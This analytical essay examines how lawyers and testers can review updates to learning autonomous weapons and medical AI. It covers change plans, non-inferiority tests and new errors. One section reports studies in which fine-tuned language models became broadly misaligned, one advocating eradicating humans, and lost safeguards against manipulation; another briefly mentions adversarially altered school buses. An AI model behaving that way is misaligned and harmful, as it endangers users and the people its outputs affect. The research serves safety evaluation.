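Often the reviewers won't know what the weapon could learn. Ten features that may or may not be present, such as tires, netting, mud or rain, give 1,024 combinations, even without counting distance or viewing angle. The order of events can matter too, and ten different patrols can happen in more than 3.6 million orders. Nobody can test all of these, so the reviewers have to rely on limits that hold whatever the weapon encounters.

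It is also difficult to decide which equipment to include. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the final report of a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, which describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together". In a network, the sensor that spots a target and the software that confirms it may change from one day to the next. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. The reviewers would then have to cover every combination the missile might join, including some with sensors that are still learning.

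Reviews may also be impractical. An underwater drone could be out of contact for two months, and an army can't easily recall a ground vehicle from a battle so that a lawyer and an engineer can examine it. If a weapon can safely go only a week between reviews and the next opportunity for one is in two months, it fails the condition.

The remaining option is to switch off learning in the field and retrain the model at a base, as an army might already do to keep its vehicles' software identical. The weapon then keeps behaving as it did when reviewers examined it, and learning no longer limits how long it can go between reviews.

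### Conditions, built-in limits and checks during operation

A reviewer who isn't satisfied with a learning weapon can approve it with conditions, such as defensive use only. Pump Court Chambers expect more and more reviews of AI weapons to end this way. Conditions on where an army uses a weapon don't restrict what the weapon learns, but they can make its mistakes less dangerous. For example, a weapon that mistakes farm vehicles for tanks is unlikely to kill a farmer if the army uses it only in an empty desert. Such a condition enlarges set A, because more behaviors are lawful where there are no civilians. The condition works only as long as commanders follow it and the desert stays empty. Buchan adds that the reviewer may have to reject the weapon if strict conditions are technically impossible or prove inadequate.

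Engineers can build limits into the weapon itself by putting the learning model behind a simpler, unchanging program that blocks certain actions. For example, the model might recommend attacking a vehicle, but the fixed program would block the attack if the vehicle were within 300 meters of a village on the map. The lawyers could review that program once and rely on it however the model changed. But the program can enforce only rules about things it can measure. It can easily measure a distance on a map, but to check whether a vehicle belongs to a farmer, it would need its own recognition model, which would make mistakes too.

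It also matters whether the weapon becomes more or less cautious as it learns. Getting better at recognizing ambulances and holding fire is hardly a legal problem, but learning to relax the limits its designers set is clearly unacceptable. Engineers could let the model become more cautious on its own and require human approval before it becomes less cautious. Even this isn't perfectly safe, because an update that makes the model more cautious about one kind of vehicle might make it less cautious about another.

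GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, proposed that states ensure a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through real-time learning. It also called for reviews of modifications that significantly affect a weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets.

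The wording on learning leaves a lot of room for interpretation. If a weapon's mission is to attack tanks and learning changes how it identifies them, its mission parameters have arguably stayed the same. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks, also mentions concern about the word "significantly" and notes that a few participants wanted the text to require new training and technical support after modifications.

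The group adopted its final report in September 2026, but states are not close to a binding rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at a conference in November. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled, and for now each state decides how much its weapons may learn.

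Runtime verification means checking a weapon while it operates, on the assumption that testing before deployment will be incomplete. Reviewers certify the weapon for a limited set of situations. Developers then monitor it in use and report problems so that the reviewers can reassess it. Supporters argue that this method catches violations while the weapon is running and gives commanders some control over a weapon they can't fully predict.

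The check answers the too-late objection only if it takes place before an attack. If software compares each proposed attack with the approved limits and stops those that fall outside them, the check works like a built-in limit. A developer who reads the logs after the patrol may discover an unlawful attack but can't prevent it. The weapon could also report its own changes and request a review, which would help with a fleet too large for people to inspect. But a model that has learned something wrong may not flag it, so separate software should produce the report.

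Dustin Lewis proposed something similar in a 2019 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). His list of 16 points for reviewers includes whether a state can set one threshold for deactivating a weapon and another for reviewing it again, and whether it can stop using a weapon once a critical safety feature has degraded. Two thresholds are useful because lawyers should look at many changes that aren't dangerous enough to justify withdrawing a weapon in the middle of a battle. In the truck example, the army might call the lawyers when the error rate reached 1.5% and deactivate the weapon at 2%.

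### Australia's life-cycle review

Australia would keep its lawyers involved from a weapon's inception until it leaves service. For the tank-recognition weapon, they could start by telling the engineers what a later review will require. This might include a record of every version, images of civilian vehicles for testing, and a way to turn off learning. These features cost much less to include in the design than to add afterward. When the army buys the weapon, the lawyers would examine the finished version and its operating limits. Once the weapon is in service, they would examine each retrained version and what the weapon had learned by itself.

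Keeping a lawyer involved throughout addresses a practical weakness of occasional reviews. A lawyer who first sees a weapon after three years of updates has to reconstruct what happened, while one who has followed it all along already knows which results looked doubtful. Pump Court Chambers similarly tells manufacturers that they can speed up later reviews by showing what each release changed and supplying test results with it. The argument makes sense even though the chambers' barristers advise such companies.

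Continuous involvement doesn't guarantee a timely review, because a lawyer can belong to the project team for years and still see the results only after the weapon has left A. The Australian approach therefore needs an interval or a threshold for each weapon, which the coverage condition could supply.

Following each weapon throughout its life also takes a lot of people, and even the few states that review weapons may not have enough lawyers to do it. Australia has tried to help states share experience by convening expert meetings. At the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts described how their countries review autonomous weapons, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The exchanges are voluntary, but they could save smaller states from inventing a procedure by themselves.

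### Faster reviews near the front

In the US Army, the legal opinion on a weapon becomes invalid if soldiers modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. The National Security Law Division, a central office of Army lawyers, must then review the weapon again. In a Lieber Institute article on disguised tanks, Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, whose main concern is speed, call this arrangement "a single point of failure" that can't keep up with the pace of innovation seen in Ukraine.

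One of their three proposals is for unit lawyers to carry out preliminary reviews and send them up for final approval as a weapon matures. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could draft the review while soldiers are still experimenting, and the central office would complete it after the Army bought the weapon. During combat operations, lower levels would get more authority to approve.

Another proposal is to let the headquarters for a theater of war handle certain reviews. In one version, the central office reviews a base system, and theater lawyers then check that any modifications comply with the law. The remaining proposal is a fast-track board at the central office that would set priorities, possibly using AI to screen requests.

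The base-system proposal seems the most promising for retrained models because the lawyers with the most time and expertise would do the hardest part of the review once, leaving a narrower question for those in the theater. A local review is faster still, but a brigade may have nobody who can interpret the test results. The fast-track board keeps the expertise in one place and would help with urgent requests that can wait several days, but probably not with those that need an answer within hours. An AI screening tool would itself need testing, because it could delay the review of a dangerous update by wrongly ranking it as routine.

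Germany's reviews of cyber tools offer another model. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano explain that Germany conducts these reviews while planning an operation and combines them with the duty to take precautions. They suggest the same for AI. A lawyer who reviewed the tank software this way would know whether farmers were harvesting in the area that week. But the conclusion would hold only for that operation, so another brigade couldn't simply copy it. Vestner and Borgesano also want states to apply greater diligence to systems that learn, which is difficult to do in the middle of a fast-moving operation.

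McKee and Colclough leave the Army to decide when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review. Without that decision, theater lawyers wouldn't know which updates they could approve themselves, but a change plan could specify them.

### A change plan for the tank-recognition weapon

An army could attach a plan like the X-ray company's to the legal review of the tank-recognition weapon. In the hypothetical plan below, the weapon chooses its own targets in open country away from civilian traffic. The numbers are again invented.

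| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Base version | The model that the central lawyers reviewed, which engineers identify by a hash of its weights |
| Permitted retraining | Add images of tanks under new disguises, so that the weapon recognizes types of tank already on its target list. The architecture and the score at which a shape counts as a tank stay the same. |
| Learning in service | Off. The weapons store sensor data, and a workshop in the theater retrains one model for all of them. |
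| Forbidden changes | New types of target, use in towns, a lower score for attacking, removal of the operator's power to call off an attack, or any rule that treats a covered vehicle as a tank unless something proves otherwise |
| Test for old mistakes | Run the base version and the new one on 2,000 stored images of civilian vehicles. The new version may not make more mistakes than the base version. |
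| Test for new mistakes | Show the new version civilian vehicles that carry the same material as the disguised tanks |
| Test for usefulness | The new version recognizes at least 80% of tanks under the new disguise |
| Provisional release | No mistakes on 40 loaded civilian vehicles. An operator must confirm every covered target. |
| Full release | No mistakes on 300 loaded civilian vehicles. The operator no longer has to confirm each covered target. |
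| Who signs | A tester from outside the workshop signs the results, a theater lawyer signs the legal finding, and the commander orders the release. The central lawyers receive the file the same day and can stop the update. |
| Stop rule | Return to the base version after any confirmed attack on a civilian vehicle, until the lawyers have reviewed the cause |
| Expiry | After 60 days or four updates, whichever comes first, the central lawyers review the latest version against the base version |

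The rule about covered vehicles comes from another of Lewis's points, "normative inversion". The law presumes that people are civilians, and a badly designed system could reverse this by treating everyone as a target until evidence showed otherwise. A model trained on hundreds of disguised tanks and few loaded farm trucks might learn such a rule without any engineer intending it.

The two release levels allow for the shortage of time. If the weapon makes no mistakes on 40 loaded vehicles, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 7%. With 300 vehicles and no mistakes, the figure falls to about 1%. An army might manage 40 vehicles in an afternoon but would need much longer for 300. Three hundred photographs of the same ten trucks wouldn't count, because the model may do well only on those trucks. Until the larger test is finished, the operator's confirmation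 compensates for the weaker evidence, although a tired operator with a poor video image won't catch every error.

Suppose the enemy covers its tanks with tires on Monday. The workshop retrains the model that night. On Tuesday, the retrained model makes 11 mistakes on the stored images, compared with 12 for the base version, and none on the first 40 loaded vehicles. It also recognizes 85% of the tire-covered tanks. The theater lawyer can sign the provisional release that evening. A week later, the testers have checked 300 loaded vehicles in total and found two mistakes. The observed error rate is 0.7%, but the true rate could be around 2%, so the weapon still needs an operator.

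The plan follows from the coverage condition. The central lawyers approve a set of possible versions in advance, and the tests are meant to keep every release within that set. The expiry date stops the theater from relying on the original review indefinitely. In the United States, senior officials could include the plan in their own approval under Directive 3000.09, so that a permitted update wouldn't count as exceeding it.

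Updating the model will not work against some disguises. If the enemy builds wooden shells that make its tanks look like hay wagons, the model may be unable to recognize the tanks without also attacking real wagons. The update then fails, and the army has to find the tanks some other way. This is frustrating for the army, but the plan is meant to reject such an update.

### What carries over from medicine

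Much of the medical method transfers easily to weapons. Reviewers can fix the permitted changes and pass marks before anyone sees the results, keep the test images away from the engineers who train the model, and compare each version with the one they approved. Testing beyond the latest problem is also useful in both fields. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a military model for one narrow setting can make it worse in others, even ones included in its original training. A weapon that an army has adjusted for months to fight in forests may do badly when its unit moves to open farmland, much as an X-ray program retrained for one hospital can fail at another.

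Unlike the program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, however, a weapon faces an enemy who will study it and look for changes it can't handle. The weapon's change plan has to be secret because an enemy who read it would learn which disguises it doesn't cover. A medical device's label can mention that the device has a change plan, and outside experts can criticize the plan. Fewer people will have a chance to spot a mistake in a secret weapons plan.

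The enemy can also interfere with what the model learns or recognizes. Buchan mentions attackers who alter a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport vehicle. An army that strikes the bus kills children and gives its enemy a propaganda victory. The workshop should therefore be suspicious of images from places the enemy controls, especially if a new disguise suddenly appears there in large numbers.

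Data from combat are scarce and hard to label. A hospital can compare an X-ray with a CT scan taken the same day, but an army may never reach a burned vehicle to find out what it was. The records will also be uneven, since soldiers are more likely to investigate the vehicles their weapon attacked than those it did not. In staged tests, the army knows what each target is, but it has to guess what civilians will be driving and carrying. A weapons plan therefore needs tighter operating limits than a medical plan with the same test results.

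The 1% in the example has no basis in the law of war, which doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Even the standard for human attackers varies. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia referred to "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, while at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". Neither phrase translates into a percentage. Whether a machine should match a trained soldier or do better is also unsettled. The FDA doesn't have one error rate for every device either, but a manufacturer can usually compare its product with an older device or a doctor. An army could test soldiers on the same images as the weapon, which would at least give the lawyers a human error rate to compare with the weapon's.

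Proportionality is even harder to put into a plan, because a test on stored images can't measure the military advantage of a particular attack. The plan for the tank weapon avoids part of the problem by keeping the weapon away from civilian traffic, but the commander still has to judge proportionality before each use.

Finally, the FDA is independent of the company that wants to sell the X-ray program, whereas the army buys, retrains and tests the weapon and also employs the lawyers who approve it. In the theater, the legal adviser works alongside a commander who may be losing soldiers to the disguised tanks. Giving the central lawyers the power to stop an update makes approval somewhat more independent of the people who want the update, but they all still work for the same government.

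## Finding out what an update changed

The change plans for the X-ray program and the tank weapon both include tests of things the engineers didn't mean to change. An update can do unnoticed damage in two ways. It can have side effects, changes in behavior outside the update's purpose, as when a model retrained on disguised tanks starts to attack farm vehicles. It can also introduce new errors, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. New errors are easy to miss if the update fixes more cases than it breaks, because average performance still improves.

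Side effects occur because a neural network uses the same weights for many cases. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples and does nothing to preserve the network's answers in other cases. If engineers fine-tune the X-ray program only on images from the new hospital, they may change weights it needs for images from the old hospitals. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs of this in language models. Narrow training shifted the models' internal activity, and the shifts for the training questions partly overlapped with the shifts for the test questions.

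### What retraining did to collapsed-lung detectors

The 2 percent figure for retrained medical devices that González and colleagues cite comes from *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024). In that paper, Wu, Wu and colleagues sorted 567 FDA authorizations, the latest from mid-2023, into 416 separate devices. Manufacturers had updated 101 of these at least once but reported retraining only six on new data. Most of the other updates added functions or marketing claims. For example, one company extended a program that found wrist fractures to cover ankles and elbows.

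Six is probably too low, because the manufacturers of 22 devices reported changing the model without explaining how, and the study couldn't count updates that companies had recorded only in their own files. There doesn't seem to be a newer count of retrained devices, although the FDA's list has roughly tripled since then. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which covers the devices authorized in 2024, found change plans in only a minority of them.

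Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles the X-ray company's problem. They trained models to detect collapsed lungs on images from one of three American sites: Stanford Health Care, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. They tested each model at a second site, fine-tuned it on 5,000 images from that site, and then tested it again at both sites. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a collapsed lung than to a random one without. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

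On average, retraining raised the AUC by 0.075 at the new site and lowered it by 0.176 at the original one. Retraining the NIH model for Beth Israel raised its AUC from 0.645 to 0.883 there but lowered it from 0.835 to 0.691 at the NIH. Retraining the Stanford model for the NIH raised its AUC only from 0.823 to 0.835 there and lowered it from 0.853 to 0.632 at Stanford. In all six combinations of sites, the AUC rose at the new site and fell at the original one, so a company that tested only at the new hospital would have seen only improvements.

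These were research models, not authorized products, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the new site's images alone. A careful manufacturer's model would probably lose less than 0.176. González and colleagues recommend rehearsal, in which engineers save some of the old cases and mix them into later training. If privacy rules prevent a company from keeping those images, it may have to keep several versions of the model and choose the most suitable one for each image.

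Models that recognize military targets also forget. *IncSAR* (2024) added new types of target to a radar-image classifier two at a time. As the types accumulated, accuracy fell by 0.78% with the paper's own method and 3.05% with a competing one. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) studies the same problem in heat-sensing drone detectors. How much a model forgets depends on how engineers train it, so a reviewer can't know how large the loss is without testing.

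### Language models that change in unrelated ways

Fine-tuning can have stranger effects on language models. In an experiment published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes advocated eradicating humans. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

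The effect varies a great deal between models, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out any that shared a subject with the training data. For each behavior, they calculated:

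shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model gave deceptive answers 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterward, the rate rose by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so the shift is 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Control models trained on the same prompts with proper answers barely changed.

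The results are limited because the researchers trained each combination only once and used other language models to grade the answers. Ministral's scores on ordinary ability tests also fell by almost seven percentage points, so some of its bad answers may have come from lost competence. A more skeptical paper, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it was highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

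A single score can miss what an update changed, which may be the most useful finding for a reviewer. Many researchers measure emergent misalignment with the same eight questions. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code averaged zero on those questions, yet their discrimination shift was 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

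A company is unlikely to train a medical product on insecure code, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which treats this as another form of forgetting, found that two language models became easier to manipulate into harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmless material such as school math problems. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also points out that harmless-looking examples can weaken safeguards, so screening the training data for harmful content isn't enough.

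In most experiments, language models became less safe after medical fine-tuning. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese safety test, compared two general models with versions fine-tuned for medicine. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical questions to 15 models. A general Llama model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions, compared with 61.2% for a medical counterpart called UltraMedical. Another medical version of the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%, so medical training doesn't have to reduce safety this much.

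The choice of test also affects the result. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training had made UltraMedical safer. A model might refuse to let a robot harm a patient and still answer a question about poisons, so two safety tests can disagree without either being wrong. Choosing training data more carefully may help preserve safety. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) ranks training examples using safety data checked by clinicians, but developers still have to balance safety against medical ability.

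There is less public evidence on military language models. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) found that making one such model answer more questions reduced its performance on other military tasks by about 2%.

These experiments provide little evidence about the X-ray program or the tank sensors. A program that only scores images can't start giving dangerous advice, and its side effects are missed cases and false alarms. The experiment with collapsed-lung detectors is much better evidence about both. The language-model results apply to medical chatbots and software that advises military staff in writing. If someone fine-tunes one of these, even on harmless data, reviewers should repeat the safety tests.

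### New errors behind a better average

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced the term "negative flips" for new errors and defined the negative flip rate as their share of all test cases. In a hypothetical example, the X-ray company tests two candidate updates on the same 1,000 images of collapsed lungs.

| Result | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions catch it | 898 | 830 |
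| Only the new version catches it | 22 | 90 |
| Only the old version catches it | 2 | 70 |
| Neither version catches it | 78 | 10 |

The old version catches 900 cases and each update catches 920, so the two updates have the same average. But update A misses two patients the old version would have caught, and update B misses 70. If most of those 70 are elderly, or come from one hospital, update B has made care worse for a recognizable group. Even if the 70 patients have nothing in common, radiologists who had learned which cases they could trust the program with would have to learn again.

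Fibresolve is a rare public example of a program whose versions were compared after an update under an FDA change plan. It analyzes chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan, and the second also uses the patient's age, sex and a breathing measurement. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study from the manufacturer, IMVARIA, compared both versions on the same 300 patients.

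The study doesn't list the new errors, but they can be calculated from its published rates. The old version diagnosed 222 patients correctly and the new one diagnosed 228. They disagreed on ten patients, so the update must have corrected eight diagnoses and introduced two errors. Both new errors and four of the corrections were among 124 patients with high-quality scans whom doctors couldn't diagnose without invasive tests and might have sent for a biopsy. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but these are the patients for whom the program's answer matters most.

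The study also reports a statistical test that seems to have compared how many patients each version diagnosed with the disease. The number was 63 for both, and the p-value was 1.00. This doesn't show that the versions performed identically, because the test would have given the same result if the new version had replaced correct diagnoses with the same number of wrong ones.

New errors are much more common when a developer replaces a whole language model. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates within families of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming tasks, the old versions had solved 121 to 296 problems, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

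*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found similar losses when language models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Of the judgments the older model got right, the newer one got 5.7% wrong after one Gemini update and 22.6% wrong after one Qwen update. The loss also depended on the prompt. For another Gemini update, it was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. So a medical company whose supplier changes the underlying model can't rely on the supplier's test results, because the supplier won't have tested with the company's prompts.

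Some regulatory tests can overlook new errors. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes China's rule that retraining on new data counts as a major change if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance. If the company can show no such difference, it manages the update itself. An update that corrected 70 cases and introduced errors in another 70 would leave average performance unchanged and could count as minor.

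Reviewers can find out which cases an update changed and decide whether the gains justify the losses. This makes more sense than demanding no new errors, which would block nearly every update, including many that help patients.

### A procedure for testing an update

The engineers should first fix the exact version they intend to release. Training involves chance, so the same data and settings can produce a good model one day and a worse one the next. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) suggests that developers state in advance how often a retraining method would miss its pass marks. Testers can then work through five steps:

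1. Rerun the old tests. Give both versions the same images or questions, under the same conditions. If a language model grades the answers, the same grader has to assess both sets, because a change in the grader could look like a change in the product.
2. Test the intended change on cases that the engineers haven't used. For the X-ray program, these would be images from the new machines. For the weapon, they would be tanks under tires.
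3. Test subgroups and sites separately. The company would report results for each hospital, type of machine and age group, and the army for each type of terrain, weather and viewing distance.
4. Probe outside the intended change. The X-ray testers might try images with pacemakers, old scars or poor exposure. The weapon's testers would try hay wagons, buses and trucks loaded with tires.
5. Compare the versions case by case. Sort the results into the four groups in the table above and have an expert look at every new error.

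Developers sometimes skip accuracy tests after an update. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a breast-screening program whose developers repeated full accuracy tests after changing its architecture, but not after fixing its code. That is risky, because a small fix to the code that resizes images can alter every image the model receives. Running stored images through the program takes little enough effort to do after every update.

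The second step requires separate data for choosing an update and for judging it. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested the common practice of accepting any update that scores better on validation data. Depending on the collection of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better on fresh data, or worse. Small gains were the least reliable, with between 38% and 64% of updates failing to improve anything when the apparent improvement was half a percentage point or less. Choosing the update with one part of the data, judging it with another, and requiring a gain that was unlikely to be luck reduced the failure rate to 1.7% or less. Most of these tests used simpler models than the X-ray program, but updates to image models can also be chosen because of a lucky score.

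Testing subgroups creates a different problem, because a test with few cases will often miss harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that made performance for one of 32 groups slightly worse than the developer allowed. A rule that approved updates unless the tests detected harm approved this one in 99.7% of trials. A non-inferiority test, which approves an update only if there is enough evidence that any harm is within the allowed limit, approved it in only 2.6%. The stricter rule needs more data, and in the paper's trial on images of handwritten digits, it kept the old version every time. González and colleagues also want manufacturers to decide before approval what they will do if an update helps some groups of patients and harms others.

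Testers could always add another vehicle or question to the fourth step, so it helps to begin close to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how near each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to behave worse on nearer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behavior. For the tank weapon, this suggests testing other vehicles with things piled on them before testing bicycles. The correlation is far from perfect, so testers should save some time for distant cases. They should also repeat tests of a language model's safeguards, because fine-tuning makes the results less consistent, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

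Weapons testers should also check whether the new version is easier to fool. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that an updated model can still classify an object correctly but lose its resistance to deliberate manipulation. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal that a retrained weapon had become more likely to mistake an altered school bus for a military vehicle.

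Comparing the two versions case by case can save labeling work, because an image that gets the same yes-or-no answer from both can't show which is better. Sunaryono describes an earlier method in which experts label only the cases where the versions disagree. In the Fibresolve study, experts would have labeled ten patients' cases instead of 300. This method finds new errors but misses those that both versions make, so testers still need some fully labeled cases.

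There isn't yet a dependable way to predict new errors without testing. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how much its answers differed from the old model's, but none worked best for every task. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which sometimes helped but also discarded correct answers from the new model.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

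Section 3 of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers part of this procedure. When testers check whether a change has degraded "critical safety features", they must use the department's best methods, and automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also look for new operating states.

An operating state describes what the system is doing at a given moment, such as searching or attacking. The state transition matrix records which states the weapon can move between. For the tank-recognition weapon at the provisional release stage, a simple one might look like this:

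| From | To searching | To tracking | To attacking | To shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking | Yes | – | Yes, but an operator must confirm covered targets | Yes |
| Attacking | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Shut down | Only on an operator's order | No | No | – |

Suppose engineers add an ambush mode to a weapon, in which it waits beside a road until a tank passes. This is a new operating state, so testers would have to find out how the weapon behaves in it, including what it does if a civilian car stops nearby. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides what additional tests a new or revised state needs.

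In the tank weapon's change plan, full release removes the operator's confirmation for covered targets, which changes the matrix entry for moving from tracking to attacking. A changed matrix can mean testing the whole system again, so the army might have to retest it at full release, even though the model's weights would be the same as in the provisional release.

Retraining alone usually changes a weapon's behavior without adding new states. The weapon still searches, tracks and attacks, and the matrix stays the same, but the weapon may now move from tracking to attacking when the vehicle is a farm truck. A tester who looked only for new states would miss this change. The directive's general rule would still cover it if the ability to tell trucks from tanks counts as a critical safety feature. The directive doesn't define that term, but it would be strange to leave this ability out.

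The directive requires a broader search than most medical change plans do. Weapons testers have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and test against realistic countermeasures by an enemy who adapts. A medical manufacturer mainly has to show that its device passes tests the company named in advance. Those tests can cover effects outside the update's purpose, but only effects that someone thought of when writing the plan.

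Medical plans specify the evidence more exactly than Directive 3000.09 does. Fibresolve's plan required the new version to meet the original's targets for overall accuracy and to be non-inferior to the previous version across subgroups. It also prohibited using the same patients for training and testing. The directive doesn't specify the number of test cases, the subgroups or the pass marks, though the director has to oversee the development of more detailed standards. To show that a safety feature hasn't degraded, testers need an earlier version to compare with, but the directive doesn't specify whether this should be the original or the latest release.

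The testers also differ in independence. The director's office is separate from the armed service that wants the weapon, whereas IMVARIA tested its own update. IMVARIA also used the same 300 patients whose data had supported the original authorization, which made the comparison between versions fair but gave weaker evidence about new patients than a fresh group would have.

Neither the directive nor the FDA's guidance specifically calls for a list of new errors. In the tank weapon's change plan, the retrained model passed one test because it made 11 mistakes on the stored images of civilian vehicles, and the base version made 12. Those 11 could be vehicles that the base version also got wrong, or all ambulances that it classified correctly. The army could find out which from the test results it already has.

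## Setting the pass mark for a series of updates

The retrained tank model passed one of its tests by making 11 mistakes on 2,000 stored images of civilian vehicles, compared with 12 for the base version. That difference could easily be luck. If the two versions made their mistakes on entirely different vehicles, the retrained model's true error rate could still be about 0.4 percentage points higher than the base version's, a large increase given that the base version got only 0.6% of the images wrong. The X-ray company's change plan lets a retrained program catch up to 2 percentage points fewer collapsed lungs on the old machines, but it also doesn't specify how sure the company must be that the real loss is no larger.

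### Testing that an update is not worse

In a non-inferiority test, the company has to show that any loss is smaller than a margin it chose beforehand. Let D be the new version's score minus the old version's, and M the margin. SE is the standard error, which measures how much D would vary by chance if the company repeated the test on other images. The update passes if:

D − z × SE ≥ −M

The value of z sets how strict the test is. At z = 1.96, an update whose true loss exactly equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, and an update with a larger loss has a smaller chance.

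The two candidate updates to the X-ray program each caught 920 of 1,000 collapsed lungs, while the old version caught 900. When both versions score the same images, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the number of images that only one version got right, divided by the total number of images. Update A differed from the old version on 24 images, so its standard error is 0.5 percentage points. Update B differed on 160, so its standard error is 1.3 points. The company can therefore be confident that update A gained at least 1 point, but update B might have lost half a point. Both updates pass with a 2-point margin, but only update A would pass with a margin of zero.

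The weaker rule approves an update unless the test detects harm, so it adds z × SE to D instead of subtracting it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a true loss of 0.20, a margin of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10, this rule approves the harmful update 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority test.

The weaker rule also rewards small tests, because they rarely detect a difference. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes a Chinese rule with this problem, under which retraining needs a new review only if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance. A company with few test images is therefore more likely to be allowed to handle the change itself.

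*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes two limits that drug regulators in the United States and Europe use to set margins. A new drug should typically keep at least half of the old drug's benefit, and it shouldn't be worse than the old drug by more than is clinically acceptable. The stricter limit applies. If the X-ray program gets patients with collapsed lungs to a radiologist 30 minutes sooner, an update that lost 20 of those minutes would fail the first limit, even if some doctors found the delay tolerable. The paper notes that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the cost of a large trial.

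A badly designed non-inferiority test is easy to pass. If every test image shows a large, obvious collapse, a poor version of the program will catch as many as a good one. *Through the looking glass*, an explanation of non-inferiority trials in medicine, contrasts this with a trial meant to prove that a drug is better, where a poor design usually makes the drug fail. European regulators suggest adding a placebo group to non-inferiority trials where that is ethical. The X-ray company could easily do something similar by testing a deliberately weakened version of its program. If that version passes, the images are too easy.

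Comparisons in live use can hide a difference too. In drug trials, some patients take the other group's treatment, which makes the two groups look more alike. If 10% do so, the chance of wrongly passing a worse drug can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. A hospital comparing two versions of the X-ray program by patient outcomes could also wrongly pass the worse one, because radiologists would catch some of the cases it missed.

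### How many images the test needs

The company can also test its program against a fixed standard. Suppose it wants to show that sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs the program catches, is above 85%, and that the true figure is 90%. The number of images with a collapsed lung that it needs is:

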